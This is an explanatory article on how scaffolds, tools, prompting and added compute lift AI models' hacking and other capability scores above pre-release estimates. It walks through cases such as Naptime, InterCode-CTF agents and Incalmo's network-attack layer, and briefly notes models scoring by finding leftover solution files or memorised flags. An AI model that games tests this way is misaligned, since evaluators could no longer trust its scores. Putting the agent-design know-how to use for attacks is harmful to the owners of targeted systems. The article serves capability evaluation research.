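# How Scaffolding, Prompting and Extra Compute Raise AI Models Above Their Pre-Release Capability Estimates

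## What is measured before release, and what can change afterwards?

Companies that develop the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release. These pre-release evaluations mostly concern whether a model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out sophisticated hacking, or do AI research on its own, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on common practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. Companies consider the results when deciding whether to release a model and with what protections.

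After a model is released, users write better prompts, connect it to new tools, build programs around it and pay for longer runs, and some of them get results that the testers never saw. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the best performance it is capable of, whether testers or users do it. A latent capability is an ability that a model has but does not show under a given test setup.

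### A score belongs to a model in a setup

A language model by itself only turns one text into another. For it to attack a practice network, testers have to place it inside a program called a scaffold (or harness). The scaffold sends the model the task and a list of tools. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it on an isolated machine and returns the output as text, and the loop repeats until the model submits an answer or exhausts its budget. The model and scaffold together form an agent, which can take a series of actions towards a goal. The budget is usually a cap on tokens, the word pieces that models read and write. This token budget limits inference compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task rather than during training.

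Even a deliberately simple setup involves many choices. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) is a study by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They ran six models on five benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They used one scaffold throughout and capped each attempt at 5 to 30 million tokens, ten to a thousand times the usual published limits. When the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary the model had written. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the runs, the scaffold reported whether each answer was correct; in the other half, it reported only that it had saved the answer. A check that shows an agent whether an attempt worked is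 called a verifier.

Changing one of these settings can change the score even though the model stays the same. Less obvious settings can matter too. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide from a network of government AI institutes (the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science), tells evaluators to record how much reasoning effort they allowed, whether safeguards were on, and which company's servers ran the model, since two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities.

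A statement such as "model X scores 40% on hacking tasks" is therefore incomplete. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) argues that a claim about capability without the setup is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". Its audit of academic papers suggests that readers often cannot find out what the setup was. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether the researchers had switched the reasoning on.

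### Tasks and units

Hacking tests are convenient because a computer can score them. The basic kind is the capture-the-flag task (CTF), which an agent solves by recovering a hidden string, the "flag". The computer checks whether the submitted string matches, so nobody needs to judge the quality of the agent's work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes one AISI test in which the model had to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that such exercises capture only limited aspects of real attacks.

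A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an agent must carry out a multi-step attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, so an agent that completes 16 of them scores 50%. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the range would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model AISI tested finished it on a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that none of them could finish it.

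Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose an agent solves 20 of 50 tasks at the first try, and 30 of the 50 at least once in ten tries. Its pass@1 is 40% and its pass@10 is 60%. The arithmetic behind the rise is simple. If the chance of solving a particular task in one attempt is p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

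1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 20%, the chance of at least one success is 67% in five attempts and 89% in ten. The higher figure matters in practice only if the user can tell which attempt succeeded. A hacker who has recovered a flag or got into a system knows that the attempt worked, but someone with ten different answers to a biology question, one of them right, may have no way to tell which one it is.

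The fourth measure, time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. If a model solves 80% of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, and a smaller share of longer ones, its 80% time horizon is one hour. Evaluators fit a curve of success rate against human task length and read the horizon off it. The horizon also depends on the setup. AISI found that one recent model's 80% horizon on short hacking tasks was around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and around 4 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a tight cap stops the model before it can finish the tasks that would have shown a longer horizon.

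### How a pre-release evaluation runs

Pre-release testing starts from a threshold that the developer has written down in advance. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and several other companies have published safety frameworks that name the abilities they would consider intolerable without safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Domain experts then work out how such a threat might unfold, and testers choose or build tests to match.

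Testers usually run the least demanding tests first. Comparing the new model with an older one on automated benchmarks takes days, and may be enough for a model well behind the frontier. For a model nearer to a threshold, testers look at specific bottlenecks, such as the laboratory troubleshooting skill that novices lack and would need to make a pathogen, and compare the model with human experts. This takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. The most demanding tests simulate a threat from start to finish. Novices attempt a safe substitute for the dangerous work, some with the model and some without it, and testers compare the two groups' success rates. Most developers keep the testing team separate from the team that builds the model, and some also have a third group decide whether to release it.

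Testers evaluate a snapshot, a saved version of the model that should be the same as, or very similar to, the one users will get. Many developers also maintain a helpful-only model, a test version without refusal training or filters, because a model that refuses to answer a question about viruses gets the same score as one that does not know the answer.

Outside testers get less access than developers do. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, had ten business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model of September 2026, through Anthropic's API and with the model's reasoning visible. METR (2026) ran only a few tests of its own and based its judgement mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and on material Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. For the successor, Mythos 5.2, METR (2026)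 dated its observations September 23, almost seven weeks before the release on November 9. METR wrote both summaries under unpaid agreements, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it.

Governments also test models, but not all of them. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model to which the UK's AISI had no early access. A month later, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a Telegraph report that the US administration had dropped its request that American developers not share unreleased models with the institute. AISI's American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a division of the Commerce Department. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported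 that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to the White House.

Someone then has to judge whether the results cross the threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 distinguishes two levels of danger in chemistry and biology: CB-1, which relates to making known weapons, and CB-2, which relates to making novel ones. Anthropic placed the model at CB-1 but not CB-2, relying on a comparison with Mythos 5.1 rather than any single score. It reasoned that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from the earlier model and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. Such comparisons are sensible when absolute pass marks are so hard to set, but if testers had underestimated the earlier model, the same error would affect the new classification.

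Developers know that a pre-release capability assessment can go out of date, because elicitation techniques often improve quickly after release. An ability that nobody could elicit at launch may be elicited months later. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends leaving a margin for better techniques, giving the assessment an expiry date, or both.

### What can change while the weights stay fixed

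Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Users of a released model can leave every one of them alone and still change a great deal. Most of the items below appear in AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*:

- the prompt, for instance by encouraging the model to break a task into parts;
- the tools, such as a command line, a Python interpreter or the internet;
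- the scaffold, which can make the model revise its work, or set several copies of it to criticise one another;
- inference compute, which can go into one long attempt or into many short ones from which the user keeps the best.

Fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen examples, is different because it changes the weights, so the resulting model is no longer the one the testers assessed. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained models to reveal certain capabilities only when given a password, then tried to bring those capabilities out without it, and fine-tuning worked best. Testers may therefore be able to use fine-tuning to roughly estimate the most that better prompting or scaffolding could achieve later.

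Safeguards can also differ between two tests of one model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply to use Mythos. A safeguard bypass gets a model to do something that its developer trained or filtered it to refuse. If a score rises only because of a bypass, the increase does not reflect better elicitation of skill.

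The elicitation gap, or headroom, can now have an exact definition:

elicitation gap = best later score − pre-release score

where both scores come from the same model on the same tasks. If testers recorded 40% before release and someone later reaches 55% with a better scaffold, the gap is 15 percentage points. (Gringras and Salahshoor's "publication elicitation gap" is another quantity, the distance between the systems that academic papers test and the systems that readers take them to be about.)

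Both conditions are easy to break. If the developer kept training the model after the testers took their snapshot, some of the difference comes from new weights. If the later team reports pass@10 where the first reported pass@1, part of the gain comes from the extra attempts rather than the new scaffold, though it may still be a real advantage to an attacker. The best later score can also only go up as more people try, so any figure for the gap is a minimum as of its date.

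### Why a success proves more than a failure

A model can do a task if there is at least one workable setup in which it succeeds, so a single genuine success is enough to show that it can. To show that it can't, testers would have to rule out every prompt, tool, scaffold and budget that anyone might later try, which no test can do.

Philosophers make a similar distinction between competence, which is having an ability, and performance, which is showing it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts an account from earlier work in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A failed run may mean only that the system did not try, or that something prevented it from succeeding. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports problems found in 6,390 records of test runs, including refusals and faults in tool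 use, neither of which is evidence that a model lacks the skill being tested.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that evaluations cannot set upper bounds on capability, because testers have no principled way of knowing whether their elicitation was the best possible. By October 2026, *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) had described it as common knowledge that tests give only a lower bound on capability.

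Failures still provide some evidence about what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart themselves point out that for misuse by people, the abilities that matter are those that people can elicit, which is a narrower target than everything the model could do. A failure after weeks of work by a skilled team, with good tools and a helpful-only model, is much better evidence than a failure on one plain prompt. A score that is still climbing when the tokens run out is a minimum, whereas one that has stayed flat across a wide range of budgets gives some reason to think that more tokens alone will not help. However, McFadyen and colleagues warn that the flat stretch may come from a time limit or a cap on the number of turns.

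Successes also need checking, because the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists ways models can score without solving the task, such as looking up benchmark answers online or finding a solution file left in the test environment. One success in fifty attempts proves that a model can do a task, but not that it can do so reliably, which matters a good deal to an attacker who gets only one try.

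## How can a model do better without being retrained?

An agent can fail a task even though its model has the skill to do it. It may have had to answer without working through the problem, guessed a fact it could have looked up, or missed an early mistake. Better prompts, better scaffolds and more compute can fix these problems without changing the model's weights.

### Reasoning, planning and tools

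A language model writes one token at a time and does a limited amount of computation for each. If it has to answer immediately, it must do the whole calculation within that limit. Step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought, lets the model write down intermediate results and use them in later steps.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how much reasoning before answering helps. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers, then a list of words, and asked for the sum of the matching numbers. Large models that had to answer directly, such as DeepSeek-V3, could not reliably handle more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, handled over 100, and GPT-5 handled 2,176. Extra training accounts for some of R1's lead, but models without that training also improved a good deal when the prompt told them to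 reason first.

Planning deals with wasted or badly ordered work. The prompt or scaffold makes the model split the task into parts and order them before it starts. But the model may carry out the plan incorrectly. In another version of the summing task, Sinha and colleagues supplied the plan and asked for only one addition per turn, with no written reasoning. The best-performing model, Qwen3-32B, still fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Splitting a task can also help with execution, because each part is shorter. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long puzzles made of simple steps, concludes that models need to split tasks this way to stay reliable.

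Tools can do work that models do badly. A calculator gets the arithmetic right, and a command line lets a model run a program instead of predicting its output. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that could use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. Toolformer beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on benchmarks of mathematics and factual knowledge. Fine-tuning it to use the tools took about 0.1% of its original training compute. Developers now usually teach models to use tools before release, so users only have to connect the tools.

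### The act-observe-repeat loop

Many agent scaffolds build on a loop that Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) proposed in *ReAct*, short for "reasoning" and "acting". The loop extends the basic cycle of command and output by having the model write a thought before each action. The thought might note what the model has learned and what it should try next. After the action, the model reads the result, called an observation, before writing its next thought.

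The ReAct loop is meant to stop a model from building on invented facts. Yao and colleagues tested it on questions that require combining several Wikipedia passages, then read samples of the wrong answers. Invented facts caused 56% of the sampled failures when the model reasoned from memory alone, and none when it used ReAct. But reasoning errors made up 47% of the failures with ReAct, against 16% without it, and the model frequently got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. ReAct's overall score was also slightly lower, at 27.4% against 29.4%. The best result, 35.1%, came from running ReAct first and, if it had not finished within seven steps, taking a majority vote among answers reasoned from memory.

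*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's gains in a text-based household game to worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the task, rather than to interleaving thoughts with actions. This is a serious objection to using ReAct to improve a model's planning. It matters less for hacking, where an agent has to run commands and read the output to find out what is on a network.

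### Why long tasks depend on recovering from errors

Observations also give an agent a chance to notice its mistakes, and on long tasks this can matter more than skill at any single step. Suppose a task has n steps, all of which must succeed, and the chance of success at each is q. If the steps are independent and the agent never repairs a mistake, its chance of finishing is qⁿ. For 32 steps at 95% each, that is

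0.95³² ≈ 19%

Now suppose the agent notices every failed step and retries it once, with the same 95% chance. A step then fails only if both tries fail, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, so the chance of finishing is

0.9975³² ≈ 92%

The practice network "The Last Ones" also has 32 steps, although they are not equally hard. Sinha and colleagues use the same reasoning to calculate how many steps a model can complete with probability s. The formula is ln(s)/ln(q), where q is the chance of completing each step. With a 50% chance of success, the agent that never retries can complete about 13 steps, and the agent that retries once can complete about 277.

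A retry is possible only if the agent notices that a step has failed. If it notices only half of its failed steps, its chance of finishing the 32 steps drops from 92% to about 43%. A retry also helps less if the first try broke something or if the agent does the same thing again.

A model's early errors can make later ones more likely. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, models without step-by-step reasoning made more mistakes later, and larger models were just as susceptible. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on stayed as accurate even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Deleting old turns helped the models that did not reason, and a scaffold can do this automatically.

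### Context compaction

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long run may fill it. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that when this happens in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold for coding, the attempt ends. Context compaction avoids this by replacing the older text with the model's own summary.

Summaries lose detail, but this often has little effect on the score. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) forced compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Two models with million-token windows scored about the same at every threshold. On a test of replicating research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 and above. The test used only three papers, with two runs on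 each.

Salle and colleagues point out that an agent's files stay on disk, so it can reread most of what a summary leaves out. But instructions may exist only in the discarded text. On a programming benchmark with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted about one rule on average. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) found that agents that had lost information or progress often repeated work until they ran out of budget.

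### Helper agents

A scaffold can run several copies of a model, each with its own context window, so the whole task doesn't have to fit in a single window. The copies can work on different parts of the task, follow different ideas or check one another's work.

Whether a team of agents does better than a single agent depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, keeping the tools, prompts and total compute the same. On financial analysis, which divides neatly into parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent. On a planning game in which each step constrains the next, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. The agents in a team had to split the token budget and condense information into messages to one another. Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent scored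 above about 45%.

Kim and colleagues found that a coordinator that checks the work limits the spread of errors. But Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, found that teams of ten agents sharing a forum, where any agent could post notes, did better without a manager to assign the work. The two results may be compatible, because an automatic scorer graded every submission in Wang and colleagues' tasks, which left less for a manager to catch. The forum teams did especially well where single agents rarely succeeded. When the task was to turn a mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check, the best of 100 separate agents scored 19.0 out of 100 on average, and the best of ten teams of ten scored 54.8.

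### Repeated attempts

The simplest way for a model to do better is to try again, since luck affects any single run. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success, known as pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 5%, a tester who runs the task once will record a failure 19 times out of 20, but the chance of at least one success is about 40% with ten attempts and about 92% with fifty.

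The formula applies to one task at a time. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) defines a benchmark's pass@k as the average of the formula over all its tasks, which differs from applying the formula to the average success rate. If an agent solves half of a benchmark's tasks 10% of the time and never solves the other half, its average success rate is again 5%, but its pass@k is 33% with ten attempts and 50% with fifty, and more attempts cannot raise it above 50%.

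*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average success rate of 27% per try on a set of 128 mathematics problems. If all the problems had been equally hard for it, it would have solved 96% of them within ten tries. The expected share calculated from its measured success rate on each problem was only 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of them. Switching to another model would have helped less than one might hope, since Gemma-7B tended to fail on the same problems.

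Attempts also stop being independent when the target changes in response to them. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a program on the attacker's own computer, which the attacker can reset as often as necessary, with a live login page that locks the account after several failures. For targets that cannot be reset, the paper allows only one attempt (k = 1). Dependence can also help the attacker. In one of the paper's methods, the model rewrites its own prompt after reading the record of a failed attempt, so that the next attempt starts with better instructions.

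### Choosing among candidates, and why hacking is a special case

Sampling many answers helps little without a way to tell which ones are correct. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) sampled up to 10,000 answers to each mathematics problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when a single answer had to be chosen, by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the share solved rose at most from 40.5% to 41.4%. On a set of real software bugs, where unit tests could identify a working fix, 250 attempts with another model raised the share solved from 15.9% to 56%.

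Iyengar shows that a verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers puts a ceiling on success. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time, and the verifier accepts every right answer and a tenth of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it will accept about 20 right answers and 8 wrong ones. A user who picks at random from those 28 will be right 71% of the time, and more attempts will not improve that. Adding more AI judges may not help much either. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics questions were accepted by at least six of eight judges.

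The verifier also has to be fast. If an expert needs a day to check each candidate, checking a hundred takes a hundred days, even if generating them cost little.

Hacking usually has an accurate verifier that takes almost no effort to run because, as Wei and colleagues note, the access or hidden information an attacker gains shows that the attack worked. That signal can guide the agent during a run and trigger the scaffold to stop starting new runs. It doesn't cover every part of a real attack, since getting into a system doesn't show whether anyone has noticed.

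*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that extra spending on hacking exercises typically allowed longer exploration and more chances to recover from mistakes, but it did not meaningfully improve results on a defensive investigation. One possible reason is that defenders have a harder time checking their work, since no flag confirms that they have reached the right conclusion.

Feedback helps agents most when they cannot check their own answers. McFadyen and colleagues gave models no tools but let them resubmit answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Resubmission added 25.2 percentage points when the scaffold reported whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 when it did not. On TerminalBench, where agents work at a command line and can test what they have built, the gains were 12.4 points with feedback and 8.4 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

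### One long attempt or many short ones

Extra compute can be spent on one longer attempt (serial) or on more attempts (parallel). A longer attempt helps an agent that was still making progress when its budget ran out, while more attempts help if it started badly and would do better starting over.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Splitting the budget raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that models work on with tools, it raised the score only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and the short attempts did better only once the total reached 9 to 10 million tokens. Three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath when the budget was split. These scores count a task as solved if any of the ten attempts was right, so a user with no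 way to tell which attempt was right would see less of the gain.

For a smaller model, Wang and colleagues found that longer runs could be poor value. On one machine-learning task, agents using Qwen3.8-27B averaged 52.0 points after six hours and 52.7 after twelve, so a second agent would have been a better use of the extra six hours. They explain results like this with a simple approximation for the expected best score from N attempts:

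best of N ≈ μ + σ√(2 ln N)

Here μ is the average score of one attempt and σ measures how much scores vary. Going from 10 attempts to 100 raises the square-root term by only about 40%. A technique that raises the average, such as a better tool, adds its full benefit however many attempts are made. An agent that scores nearly the same every time has a small σ and gains little from being run again. The approximation assumes that scores follow a bell curve. For 9 of 12 tasks, it correctly predicted whether teams of ten would beat single agents.

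For multi-step attacks, each attempt also has to be long enough to complete the attack. If an agent needs 30 million tokens to get through a network, 30 attempts of one million tokens each will all end too early.

### How a scaffold can lower a score

The scaffold determines what the model reads, how its commands are interpreted, and when it retries or stops. A fault in any of these can look like a weakness of the model. Liu and Han ran Qwen3.8-27B on 445 software-repair tasks in three scaffolds, and it scored 8 to 9 percentage points lower in OpenCode than in the other two. The lower score was associated with replies that hit the output-length limit, which OpenCode did not prompt the model to continue. They also cite an earlier comparison in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter connecting it to the benchmark and 73.4% with the full adapter.

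Adding scaffolding can also lower a model's performance. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, concludes that a scaffold's effectiveness depends more on how well its interface suits the model than on how many features it has. In a test of only 15 tasks in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), all three models scored lowest with ReAct. Changing the setting moved one model's score by up to four tasks, but chance alone could account for a difference of about two.

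A scaffolding choice that harms one model may not harm another. When Salle and colleagues deleted earlier reasoning before each summary, GPT-5.4's score on replicating papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, but Claude Opus 4.6's did not fall. OpenCode, which did badly with Qwen3.8-27B, scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on 45 harder tasks when both used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A tester who reuses last year's scaffold for a new model could therefore underestimate the model without seeing any obvious fault.

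Repeated runs are needed to tell whether a poor result comes from the scaffold or from chance. Liu and Han found that switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome on 13% of those 45 tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold unchanged.

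## How far have purpose-built agents raised hacking scores?

In 2024, two research teams built better agents for hacking tests on which language models had done badly, and reported scores of 95% to 100%. These scores are hard to compare with earlier ones because the models, task sets and scoring rules sometimes changed along with the scaffolds. But both teams published enough detail to estimate how much the same model gained on the same tasks.

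### Project Naptime

The earlier case began with *CyberSecEval 2* (2024), a set of tests from Meta. In some of them, the model gets a small program with a planted flaw and has to supply an input that triggers it. In the buffer overflow tests, the input must overflow the memory reserved for it and change a neighbouring value. A model gets half a point for changing the value at all and a full point for changing it to a number in the required range. A harder group of tests covers more kinds of memory error. Most models scored zero on the buffer overflow tests, and Meta's researchers concluded that language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt hacking or the defence against it.

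Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the setup made the tests unrealistically difficult. The model received a program's source code and had to answer without reasoning in writing or running the program to see how close it had come. Human researchers guess, test the guess and adjust it, so Glazunov and Brand built an agent called Naptime that could do the same.

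The agent had four tools:

- a code browser, which showed any function or variable and where the program used it;
- a Python interpreter, for exact calculations and for building complicated inputs;
- a debugger, which ran the program on a chosen input and let the agent inspect what happened inside it;
- a reporter, through which the agent could declare success or give up.

When the agent declared success, the scaffold checked the claim automatically. Each attempt could last up to 16 steps. Glazunov and Brand had hoped that a model would consider several hypotheses within one attempt, but this proved very inefficient, so they ran up to 20 independent attempts instead.

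GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, scored as follows with Meta's original prompt and with Naptime:

| Test | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 2% | 20% | 71% | 100% |
| Advanced memory corruption | 32% | 42% | 36% | 76% |
| The same, without an unintended shortcut | 26% | 32% | 32% | 55% |

On the buffer overflow tests, most of the gain came from the agent rather than from extra attempts. GPT-4 Turbo scored 71% in a single attempt with Naptime, but 20% in 20 attempts with the original prompt. That 20% consisted entirely of half points, as the model never fully solved a test until it could reason and use tools.

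On the memory corruption test, Glazunov and Brand announced a rise from 24% to 76%, but GPT-4 Turbo's own score in Meta's study was 16%. They added a tool that detects memory errors more consistently, which doubled that score to 32% with no change to the prompt. They also noticed that some of the programs crashed on any unexpected character, which allowed an easy solution that the test's designers had not intended. With that shortcut removed, the fair comparison is between 26% and 55%.

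In the corrected figures, tools and repeated attempts also worked much better together than separately. Naptime's tools added 6 percentage points with one attempt, 20 attempts added 6 points with the original prompt, and the two together added 29 points. This may be because an agent with tools can investigate a different idea in each attempt, while a model that only reads the code tends to make similar guesses.

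Weaker models gained less. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 21% on the buffer overflow tests after 20 Naptime attempts, against 19% with the original prompt. Glazunov and Brand suggest that a model must be able to chain several tool calls reliably before such an agent helps it. But Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model, was held back because neither prompt specified that the task was to exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, its Naptime score rose from 26% to as much as 72%.

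Every program in Glazunov and Brand's tests contained a flaw, and the agent knew how its input would reach the program. With real software, much of a security researcher's work is deciding where to look. Glazunov and Brand did not claim to have built an autonomous security researcher.

Meta later gave a similar warning about its own tests of a coding model. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) says the hacking tests may underestimate what the model could do with richer scaffolding.

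### InterCode-CTF, from 29% to 95%

The other case is InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 capture-the-flag tasks from a practice site for high-school students. Its creators reported in 2023 that GPT-4 solved 40%. In March 2024, Google DeepMind reported 29% for Gemini 1.0. That September, an agent called EnIGMA, which had special tools for working with interactive programs, reached 72%. In December, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) that a much simpler agent reached 95%.

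The 29% score belongs to Gemini 1.0 and the 95% score to an agent that combined two later OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, so the rise does not measure the effect of better elicitation. Google's report on Gemini 1.0, *Gemini* (2023), describes hacking tests with a command line, in which the models solved entry-level challenges but struggled with longer exploration and planning. Turtayev and colleagues did not run Gemini in their agent, so their results cannot show how much of that weakness came from the setup.

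The task sets differed too. DeepMind used 81 of the 100 tasks. Turtayev and colleagues used 85, dropping 15 they considered unworkable, mostly because they needed online resources that were no longer available. The difference in task sets alone can change a score noticeably. GPT-4 solved 40 tasks both in the original study and when Turtayev and colleagues ran a similar basic agent, but its score was 40% in the first case and 47% in the second. If EnIGMA solved none of the 15 dropped tasks, its 72 successes would be 85% of the smaller set.

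GPT-4o's results offer a cleaner comparison because Turtayev and colleagues ran it on the same 85 tasks throughout. In the basic agent, the model could issue ten commands per attempt and saw only the last five commands and their results, with each result cut to 500 characters. GPT-4o solved 26 tasks (30%) in one attempt and 43 (50%) in ten.

Several faults visible in the logs had little to do with hacking skill. Agents often found the flag but ran out of turns before submitting it. Turtayev and colleagues gave the model its full history, longer outputs and up to 30 turns. They installed missing programs that it had tried to use and required a fixed format for its commands. They also adopted the ReAct loop and added a planning step partway through. With these changes, GPT-4o alone solved 79 tasks (92%) in five attempts.

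GPT-4o's score rose by 62 percentage points, from 30% to 92%. Extra attempts with the basic agent account for 20 of those points. The other 42 come from the better agent and may understate its effect, because it had only five attempts per task while the basic agent had ten. The better agent's longer attempts explain little of the difference. When Turtayev and colleagues limited the full agent, with o1-preview assigned to planning, to ten turns per attempt, it still solved 77 tasks. It had at most 50 turns per task over five attempts, half as many as the basic agent had over ten.

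A poor scaffold can also make model rankings misleading. In the basic agent, GPT-4 solved 40 tasks on the first attempt, while the newer GPT-4o solved only 26. A tester who stopped there would have concluded that GPT-4o was the weaker hacker, even though it could solve 79 of the tasks in a better setup.

To find out which parts of their best agent mattered, Turtayev and colleagues changed one at a time:

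| Change to the best agent | Tasks solved, of 85 |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o plans, instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| No extra software installed | 78 |
| 10-second limit on each command, instead of 5 minutes | 78 |
| 10 turns, instead of 30 | 77 |
| No fixed format for commands | 73 |
| GPT-4o-mini writes thoughts and actions, instead of GPT-4o | 71 |

No single component explains the gain. Dropping the fixed format, which mainly helps the scaffold identify which action the model has chosen, lowered the score more than any other change except switching to a smaller model. Differences of two or three tasks could easily be due to chance. Turtayev and colleagues credit ReAct with the largest improvement, but none of these variants removed it. They also tried Tree of Thoughts, a more elaborate method that explores several branches of a solution and keeps the most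 promising, but it worked less well than running ReAct several times.

The small model GPT-4o-mini solved 71 tasks in five attempts with o1-preview planning for it, while GPT-4 had solved 53 in ten attempts with the basic agent.

Some of the success may come from memorized answers. The tasks had been public for years, and an agent built on an older model occasionally submitted flags from other tasks. Turtayev and colleagues therefore told an agent to submit flags without solving anything. It got nine right, seven of them within two turns, which they took as a sign that those tasks were straightforward. In a separate run, the agent used a web address from one task while working on another, although its instructions didn't contain that address. They concluded that the training data probably included part of the benchmark.

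This contamination weakens comparisons between models, since GPT-4o may have been trained on tasks that Gemini was not. It matters less for GPT-4o's own improvement, because the model had the same training when it scored 30%. More turns and attempts could have given it more chances to use what it had memorized, but nine tasks are too few to explain a gain of 53.

### Attacks on whole networks

Most of these tasks involve a single program or machine, but a real break-in may involve several. An attacker might enter through a public web server, find a password there, use it to reach a database and copy the data out. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 computers to test agents on such attacks. Some imitate real incidents, such as the 2017 theft of data from the credit agency Equifax. An agent had five tries at each network, each lasting up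 to 75 minutes. It succeeded if, in any try, it obtained at least one critical asset, which could be a data file or full control of an important computer.

The best conventional agent used Claude Sonnet 4, a command line and a prompt that the researchers wrote with a specialist at an AI company. It succeeded on 3 of the 40 networks. The researchers examined this agent's logs with several models and classed 47% to 90% of its tasks as irrelevant to the attack. The agent also often chose a sensible step but got the commands wrong. Long outputs added to its problems, and a single command returned more than 30,000 characters of file names.

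Incalmo puts a translation layer between the model and the network. The model writes short programs instead of individual commands. These programs combine five kinds of task: scan a network, move to another computer, gain higher privileges, look for information, and copy data out. Ordinary code with no language model then carries out each task, using a library of attacks on known weaknesses. A database records what the agent has discovered, so the model can look up facts as needed instead of searching a long transcript. Another service works out possible routes through the network.

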